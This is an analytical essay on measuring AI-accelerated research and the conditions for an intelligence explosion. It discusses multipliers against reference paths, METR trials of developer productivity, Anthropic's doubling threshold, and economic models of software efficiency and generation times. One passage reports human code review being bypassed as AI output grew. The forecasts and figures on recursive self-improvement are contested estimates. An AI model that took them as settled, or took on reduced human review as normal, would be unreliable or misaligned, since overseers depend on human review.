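Suppose we can rank five levels of AI capability, A to E, but have no idea how far apart they are. Without AI's help, research would reach A at the start of 2026, B at the start of 2027, and so on until E at the start of 2030. Call this the reference path. With AI's help, research reaches A at the start of 2026, C at the start of 2027 and E in the middle of 2027. Getting from A to C took one year instead of two, so the multiplier was 2. Getting from C to E took six months instead of two years, so the multiplier was 4. We can therefore tell that research sped up without knowing whether the step from C to E was larger than the step from A to C.

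Let b(s) be the level that the reference path reaches by date s, and c(t) the level that research actually reaches by date t. For each t there is a matching date s at which b(s) = c(t). The multiplier is ds/dt, the rate at which the matching date moves forward as real time passes.

Relabelling the levels with any function f that keeps them in the same order does not change the multiplier, because f(b(s)) and f(c(t)) are equal exactly when b(s) and c(t) are equal, so every matching date stays the same. The multiplier is c′(t)/b′(s), the slope of the actual path divided by the slope of the reference path. Relabelling multiplies both slopes by the same factor, which cancels, but only because we compare the slopes at the same level. If we compared them on the same date, when actual research might be far ahead of the reference path, relabelling could stretch one slope more than the other.

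We can test this on Bostrom's curve, which a change of labels turned into a straight line. In his equation, the term without feedback would double intelligence every 18 months, so we use that growth as the reference path, I = 2^(s/18), with s in months. The multiplier is then 1 + I. It starts at 2, reaches 3 when intelligence has doubled, and passes 1,000 just before the curve becomes infinite.

Under the other set of labels, the actual path is the straight line J = t/18, and the reference path becomes J = 1 − log₂(1 + 2^(−s/18)), which flattens out as it approaches 1. The ratio of their slopes is still 1 + I. If the reference path is right, both graphs show the same explosion, even though a straight line doesn't look like one.

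In effect, the definition scores each level by the date at which research would have reached it without AI, rather than on a scale of intelligence. Dates form an interval scale, so a two-year gap between scores stands for two years of research without AI. A critic therefore can't replace these scores with others that keep the same order.

Not all the milestones in the forecasts avoid the need for a scale of intelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher by comparing gaps, as Chalmers does with AI++. They measure these gaps by counting doublings in the value of each researcher's labour. But they also define artificial superintelligence by a gap at every cognitive task, and it is unclear what a doubling of ability would be in diplomacy, for example. The AI Futures Model adds a milestone that avoids this problem because it requires only a ranking. An AI reaches it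 by being at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### The choice of reference path

The definition of research speed depends on the reference path instead of a scale of intelligence, and nobody can observe that path. Once a company's researchers use AI, we can see what they achieve with it but not what the company would have achieved without it over the same years. Experiments can compare people working with and without AI on particular tasks, but it is much harder to make that comparison for a whole company's research over several years.

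There is also more than one possible path without AI to compare against, because what people would have achieved depends on their number and their hardware. For example, the actual research could reach the same five levels on the same dates, but be compared with a company that starts with a smaller staff and hires many more people at the start of 2029.

| Level | Actual date | Reference path with steady staff | Reference path with late hiring |
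| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | start of 2026 | start of 2026 | start of 2026 |
| C | start of 2027 | start of 2028 | start of 2029 |
| E | middle of 2027 | start of 2030 | start of 2030 |
| Multiplier from A to C | | 2 | 3 |
| Multiplier from C to E | | 4 | 2 |

The multiplier doubles when measured against the company with steady staff but falls from 3 to 2 when measured against the one that hires late, even though the AI systems are the same and reach each level on the same day. So the choice of reference path can decide whether the multiplier is rising, which is what the restated hypothesis is about. Whether there is an explosion no longer depends on how the levels are labelled, but it can depend on the staffing assumed for the reference company.

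Kokotajlo and Lifland faced a version of this problem. If each company's multiplier depended on its own workforce, a company could raise its multiplier by firing researchers whom AI had made obsolete, even if the AI hadn't changed. Extra computing power would also raise it, since AI can make better use of large amounts of it than people can. They therefore fix the reference path to the projected staff and hardware of OpenBrain, the fictional company in their scenario, and apply it to every real company. This makes the multipliers comparable but less relevant to any particular company. They call it the least bad solution they have found.

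Another option is to use history as the reference path, as Anthropic does with progress from 2018 to 2024. The advantage is that this path actually happened, but it ended in 2024, and AI in 2026 has passed every level on it. To say how long newer progress would have taken at the old pace, we have to extend the path, and the extension depends on the scale of intelligence we choose.

For example, suppose the best AI system scored 1 on some test in 2022, 2 in 2023, 4 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. If the old pace was one doubling a year, the last step is two years of progress in one, which just meets a threshold of 2x. If the old pace was the average gain of 1.5 points a year, the last step is eight years of progress. If the scores only rank the systems, there is no reason to prefer either answer, so the scale objection applies again in full.

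MacAskill and Moorhouse face the same difficulty when they extend the last century's rate of progress to 2125, because the growth economics equation they use assumes a scale of technology. Their historical thought experiment, in which everything from 1925 to 2025 happens within a decade, needs no such equation, because that century's progress is already on record.

### Levels that people would never reach

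Human researchers might never reach some levels on their own. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilisation could never have made, just as chimpanzees could never have made ours. The multiplier would then literally be infinite, and they aren't sure how to handle this. They suggest reading a figure such as 1,000,000 as a loose average across areas, with a multiplier of 1,000 in some and a much higher or infinite one in others.

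There is no date s at which b(s) = c(t), so the multiplier is undefined rather than infinite. Even before that point, it can become nearly meaningless. The last gap in their table has a median of 95 human-only years, but its 80 percent range runs from 2.4 years to a million, and an estimate of what people would achieve after a million years of research on unchanged hardware doesn't really measure anything.

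The singularity hypothesis makes its boldest claims about machines far beyond the human level, where the multiplier no longer works. We can still make the threshold claim that an AI system has passed every level people could reach unaided, because that claim requires only a ranking, but we can't say how fast the system is progressing beyond that point. The multiplier is best suited to the earlier part of an intelligence explosion, when AI is speeding up work that people could have done more slowly.

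### Progress on several fronts

The definition also assumes that we can always say which of two states of research is further ahead. Suppose that AI-assisted research has reached level 9 in mathematics and level 1 in medicine, while the reference path goes through level 3 in both. Neither state is ahead overall. The two paths may never match, in which case there is no matching date and no multiplier.

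Something like this is likely even within AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that different AI abilities may lead companies to pursue different research agendas, but they tell forecasters to reduce the differences to "a single dimension for simplicity". Critics of a single scale of intelligence object to exactly this simplification.

One remedy is to give each field its own multiplier. Each would be independent of scale, and we could still make a strong overall claim, such as that every field will make a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim this. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive, and they argue that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest. They write that enough progress elsewhere could amount to a century's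 worth even if medicine made none.

An average speedup across fields depends on how the fields are weighted. If mathematics moves 19 times as fast and medicine doesn't speed up, the average multiplier is 10 with equal weights but only 2.8 if medicine counts for nine times as much. The weights depend on what we care about, not only on facts about research, so a patient and a mathematician could reasonably disagree about whether a century of progress had taken place.

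### Whose clock measures the speed-up?

The definition so far assumes calendar time. In *Can intelligence explode?*, an article prompted by Chalmers's, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) considers what happens without an outside clock. He separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and compares what participants would experience with what human observers would see. If everything sped up together, only an outside observer could tell, because the participants' clocks would speed up along with their thoughts and experiments.

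Chalmers's speed explosion shows how much depends on which clock is used to measure research speed. A new generation of machines always arrives every two years by the machines' own clocks, so the pace never changes by that measure, and the explosion appears only on an ordinary clock.

The same is true of the forecast multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman AI researchers complete tasks 30 times as fast as the best people, so each does 30 years of a top researcher's work in a calendar year. With a multiplier of 25, people would see research advance in that year by as much as it would in 25 years without AI. Relative to the work each AI researcher does, though, progress would be slightly slower than it was for people working without AI.

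MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion from history. They argue that a speed-up matters because technology can accelerate while people and institutions can't. If every process sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same way, only sooner. A tenfold speed-up in technology alone would be like living through the past century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Compressed tenfold, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

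## What do measurements of AI-assisted research speed show?

To test whether AI speeds up work, researchers have timed programmers with and without it and counted what programmers and AI companies produce. The results depend heavily on what they measure.

### Timing the same tasks with and without AI

One randomized trial found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) studied 16 developers who completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

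Those tools are from the first half of 2025, so the slowdown result is out of date. The developers' misjudgement matters more, because AI companies still publish figures based on their staff's estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut completion times by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones, though both estimates are consistent with no effect. Even an 18 percent cut would let a developer finish only about 1.2 times as many tasks in a day.

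METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, and this problem will get worse as fewer people agree to work without AI. Some participants also ran several agents at once and found it hard to report how long each task had taken.

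### From lines of code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, avoid this problem by following developers in their ordinary work. They combined the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of the AI tools those developers used. They compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't. The gains from the most autonomous tools shrank at each stage from writing code to releasing software.

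| What the study counts | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | 180% |
| Pull requests (proposed changes that others review) | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Software releases | 20% or 30% |

LeadDev, a publication for software managers, reports that releases rose 20 percent in the study, while MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, reports 30 percent. Developers are therefore at most 1.3 times as productive measured by releases, but 8.4 times as productive measured by lines of code. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

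They attribute the pattern to weak links, which are steps that still depend on people and hold back the rest. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At an elasticity of 0, extra AI effort would be useless without more human effort to match it. At 1, a given percentage increase in AI effort would raise output by a fixed percentage, however little human effort went with it.

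Review is one such weak link. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set a target of doubling output with AI. The developers came to merge about twice as much work into the shared code as before. But the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Changes written by AI were larger and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging. The paper concludes that the company kept pace by bypassing human reviewers more often, since they did not get faster. Merged changes were therefore less likely than before to have a person's approval, so the amounts of work merged before and after are not quite comparable.

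Most software development isn't research, and there is less evidence on research output. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that those who used coding agents posted more working papers. Only 20 percent used them, and researchers at top universities were 40 percent more likely to do so than others, so the users may already have been more productive.

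### What the AI companies count

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make AI training code run faster. Claude made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures measure only the speed of the code. A company that handed this step to Claude would still have to choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and interpret the results.

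Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who stresses that some colleagues disagree, calculated what this implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which each researcher's total output rises. His simplest formula is:

researcher uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent on coding before AI)

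If researchers used to spend half their time coding, now write eight times as much code, and AI helps only with coding, uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The formula assumes an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, but Kwa shows that the result barely depends on this. At an elasticity of 0.5, coding is a poor substitute for other work, so researchers would spend the time they save on other work. They would write eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, and uplift would be 2.75. At an elasticity of 3, researchers would spend almost all their time coding, so AI would need to make coding only 4.2 times as fast, and uplift would be 3.07.

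If the elasticity were 0.25, as Demirer and colleagues estimate, AI would need to have made coding roughly 270 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The two elasticities measure different things, since one concerns how work is split between AI and people and the other how it is split between coding and everything else. But the mismatch may also be a sign that much of the extra code is worth less than the code people used to write.

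In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines of code for their tasks when they could use AI, by a rough central estimate. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, its output has risen about 4.4-fold. Uplift would then be close to 2 in a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code. Researchers may also be writing programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, or coding more because it has become more fun. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5.

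Research speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.5 makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

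OpenAI reported that its coding agents logged 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that the rise coincided with more computing power as well as greater use of agents.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

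The technology writer Ramez Naam argued against an imminent explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's first figures for real research tasks as flat. The November figures are not flat, though OpenAI changed its method in between. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam now argues that progress on real work is much slower than forecasters predicted. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

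Naam's figures are good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence against a speed-up, because a researcher can save time with an assistant that often fails. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions.

### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the company's overall rate of progress, so Anthropic has to judge whether this has happened. In April 2026, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling". In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold either. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic again found no sustained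 doubling due to AI in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, but estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Outsiders have had few ways to check these judgements. Kwa notes that Anthropic's method isn't public. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. It also relied on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

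METR then studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews with staff. The main public evidence in its November report is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

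The estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. It was about 1.7 in Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't changed.

It is less clear how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's researchers put AI's share at around 80 percent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but they consider this estimate very uncertain. They are confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. They also warn that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex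 Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

Staff gave much higher estimates than METR. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. The developers in METR's 2025 trial could not tell whether AI had sped them up.

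Readers can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included the breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. That breakdown would help to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

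The redactions are a reasonable precaution if the details would speed up competitors, but they leave the public dependent on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration then under way.

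### Which figure estimates the research-speed multiplier?

METR's 1.9 comes closest to a research-speed multiplier, because it compares the progress of a whole company with an earlier pace. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Kwa's calculation from lines of code also gives about 1.7, which is mildly reassuring, although both calculations start from Anthropic's data.

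Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition leaves out growth in computing power, so it would give a higher multiplier. The rough conversion that turned an overall speed-up of 2 into a multiplier of 3 turns a speed-up of 1.7 into a multiplier of about 2.4, well below the 5 they expect from a superhuman coder.

METR's estimate, like any multiplier that extends a past pace, also depends on how capability is measured, and a different measure can give a very different history. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes tracking how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by this measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training, which the measure doesn't cover.

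Prediction then improved sharply in 2026. With those three years as the reference path, the multiplier would be very large, because the old pace was close to zero. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. We can't tell from the shape of either curve how much AI contributed.

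Another way to estimate AI's contribution is to ask what researchers would give up to keep it. OpenAI asked its researchers this about keeping their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. If 60 percent of a team with agents gets as much done as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that is a research speed-up of about 1.3, and the answer about computing power gives about 1.2. These conversions are crude, and the answers are still opinions, but people may think harder about a trade than about a multiple such as 12.

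A better test would measure research results on a scale with fixed units and compare them with what people achieved. METR has tried this on a small scale with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1 percent improvement cost people about $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. At budgets above $3,300, people were better value than any of the models.

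METR could repeat this test with each new model, and readers don't need a scale of intelligence to interpret the results. But the speedrun is one narrow problem with an immediate score, and much of a company's research is broader and can't be scored immediately.

To measure the multiplier for a whole company, someone would have to randomly assign teams to work with or without AI for months, give them the same computing power, agree in advance how to measure results, and let outsiders publish the data. METR has considered randomising by person, as well as shorter trials with higher pay to stop people dropping out. Short trials might not capture much beyond individual tasks, and a long one would be expensive. By the OpenAI researchers' valuation, giving up agents for three months would be as bad for a team as losing 40 percent of its members.

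## When does a growing supply of AI research labour become an explosion?

In an explosion, each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. A single speed-up, such as a company's research running 1.7 times as fast with AI, doesn't show whether that is happening. Economists study the question with a model of software efficiency, which is how much work of a fixed quality an AI system does per unit of computing power. When efficiency rises, a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can look for further gains. Using the model requires counting the researchers but not measuring their intelligence.

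### How the efficiency model works

The model builds on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of technology. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it as:

rate of change of A = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, describes how the speed of progress changes as more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent is lower if they duplicate one another's work or lose time coordinating.

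The exponent β, which is above 0, describes how much harder ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Thorstad counts this growing difficulty among his five reasons for doubting the singularity hypothesis. If the number of researchers never changed, any β above 0 would prevent even exponential growth.

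AI changes the result because the number of AI researchers depends on efficiency. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model AI that does research as well as people do. As Ord explains, the supply of AI labour is then the computing power C that a company devotes to research, multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Putting CA in place of L gives:

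rate of change of A = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Suppose C is fixed. If λ is greater than β, the exponent on A is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic, so A approaches infinity in finite time. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is less than β, growth is slower than exponential.

To see why, suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, so does AI labour, and the extra labour alone would multiply the percentage growth rate by 2^0.75, or about 1.68. Ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the rate by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71. Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by about 1.19, so the next doubling takes about 16 percent less time. If β is 1 instead, the growth rate falls to about 0.84 times its previous value, and the next doubling takes about 19 percent longer.

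The exponents on A in these two cases are 1.25 and 0.75. The table shows how A grows if it starts at 1 and the constant δC^λ equals 1.

| Time, t | Exponent 0.75 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 55 | infinite |

The model therefore includes Thorstad's point about ideas, but an explosion is still possible if extra AI labour outweighs the extra difficulty. This would be hard to judge early on, because the table's three columns are close together at t = 1 and real measurements of efficiency are rough.

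### Why efficiency has a ratio scale

Doubling efficiency increases the supply of AI labour as much as doubling computing power does. If an AI system needs eight chips to do one researcher's work, a company with 8,000 chips can run 1,000 AI researchers. An improvement that cuts the requirement to four chips lets it run 2,000, as would buying another 8,000 chips. Because chips can be counted from zero, "twice as efficient" has a fixed meaning, which is that the same work takes half as many chips.

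Multiplying efficiency, A, by the number of chips gives the number of researchers. This would no longer hold if we replaced A with its logarithm, so the relabelling that undermined claims about intelligence doesn't work here. We can change only the unit of efficiency, which leaves its ratios the same. Efficiency is therefore a self-amplifying quantity with meaningful ratios, which Chalmers's argument lacked.

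This works only if the quality of the work stays fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms have cut the training time needed to do this about 700-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The figure could be quite different for another standard of work. They report a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that efficiency in pretraining, the first stage of training, grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Each standard of work has its own ratio scale, and these scales need not agree.

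### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. An explosion requires a ratio above 1. In a 2024 study, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated the returns for software. For linear programming, a common kind of optimisation problem, their 90 percent range was 0.82 to 2.42, which is consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion.

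Researchers can also estimate returns from two growth rates. If efficiency has grown at a steady percentage rate while research effort grew too, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. The returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives returns of about 1, the threshold for an explosion.

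They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. The table below converts them into returns, keeping the assumption that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5x | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest scale | 2.5x | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3x | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 |
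| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10x | 2.1 |

Part of the spread arises because the rows measure different things. None of them directly measures the efficiency that matters in the model, which is the cost of running AI researchers. Research effort may also be growing faster than the table assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is more than tripling each year, the same efficiency gains imply lower returns.

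Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He treats the share of research tasks that AI can do as a second condition, and 49 percent of his simulations produce an explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

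Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent. Its estimates were higher for feedback loops that run through hardware, at about 65 percent for better chip designs and 80 percent for producing more chips. Davidson and colleagues add the effect of a growing economy that pays for further research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. These figures are imprecise, but we know what to measure to make them more precise, which we did not when the hypothesis was stated in terms of intelligence.

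### How strong is the loop now?

The efficiency model begins when AI can already do research as well as people can. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the work. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that improves the algorithms. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

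returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

They set the first factor at 1. For the last, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models have gained about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. They assume that better algorithms work like extra compute. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent.

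To see how close this is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic's staff have since estimated a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high, and Kwa's estimate of 2.5 would give less than 6 percent. They conclude that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

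Their conclusion depends on returns of 1. With returns of 2.1, the highest in the table, the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, and a fourfold gain would be enough, though a 2.5-fold gain still wouldn't. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The scale objection doesn't apply to this calculation, even though it uses a capability index, because capability is the result of one link and the cause of the next. If we rescaled capability so that it responded twice as strongly to efficiency, research effort would respond half as strongly to capability, and the product would be unchanged, as Cunningham and colleagues point out in a footnote.

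This protects only the claim that efficiency accelerates. Whether capability accelerates depends on the scale used to measure it. If efficiency triples every year, the index rises by about 7 points a year, which is linear growth. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the index, so with the same progress, capability grows more than 1,200-fold a year.

### Experiments, chips and duplicated work

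The efficiency model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Companies also need it for experiments and final training runs. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs.

A fixed supply of computing power for experiments can turn an explosion into a slowdown, because doubling AI labour then adds less to research progress. By Greenblatt's formula, λ in the worked example falls from 0.75 to 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.41. This is below β (0.5), so each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last.

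One reply is that better algorithms reduce the number of chips each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Doubling efficiency then doubles both the researchers and their experiments, and λ returns to 0.75. This reply fails if researchers can learn what they need only from very large training runs. The evidence that algorithms have improved fastest at large scale is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available training compute sets a limit on AI capability that better algorithms cannot raise. With a fixed number of chips, capability would then eventually stop improving.

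There is little direct evidence on how far labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Tadepalli leaves experiments and training out of his model, so his 49 percent doesn't account for either becoming a bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists a shortage of training data as another possible limit on software progress.

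Given enough time, companies could buy more chips, and rising revenue from AI would help pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. The economic loops could still extend an acceleration that began with software.

The model also assumes that λ never changes. The research institute Epoch AI points out that doubling the number of researchers would then always speed up progress by the same proportion, however many there were already. That is implausible, because researchers can work in parallel only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. If λ fell from 0.75 to 0.4 once there were a million AI researchers, progress in the worked example would explode up to that point and then slow down. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but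 that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

### Infinite growth needs ever shorter generations

Even if λ stays above β, the equation's infinite growth depends partly on treating feedback as continuous, with every tiny improvement immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, an improvement has to go into a new model, or at least a new version of the software, before it can help. Ord calls the time taken by one round of this feedback loop the generation time.

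If the exponent is 1.25 and improvements take effect only once per unit of time, efficiency goes from 1 to 2, 4.4, 10.7 and 30 by t = 4, when the continuous equation gives infinity. Growth is still faster than exponential, since efficiency rises 2-fold in the first generation and 2.8-fold in the fourth. But efficiency remains finite after any finite number of generations.

For A to become infinite by some date, infinitely many generations must fit in before that date. Ord shows that this happens only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., infinitely many fit into one unit of time. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., their total grows without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters. A loop that adds the same amount every generation can reach infinity if the generations shorten quickly enough, but one that makes enormous leaps at fixed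 intervals can't. Chalmers's speed explosion meets the condition because each machine takes half as long as the last to produce a successor.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can approach zero. An AI system might redesign the software around it in seconds, but designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the current method of printing chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the generations, then settle into a much faster exponential, then level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the length of the development cycle as a limit once research becomes fast enough. It adds that companies sharing improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single company is.

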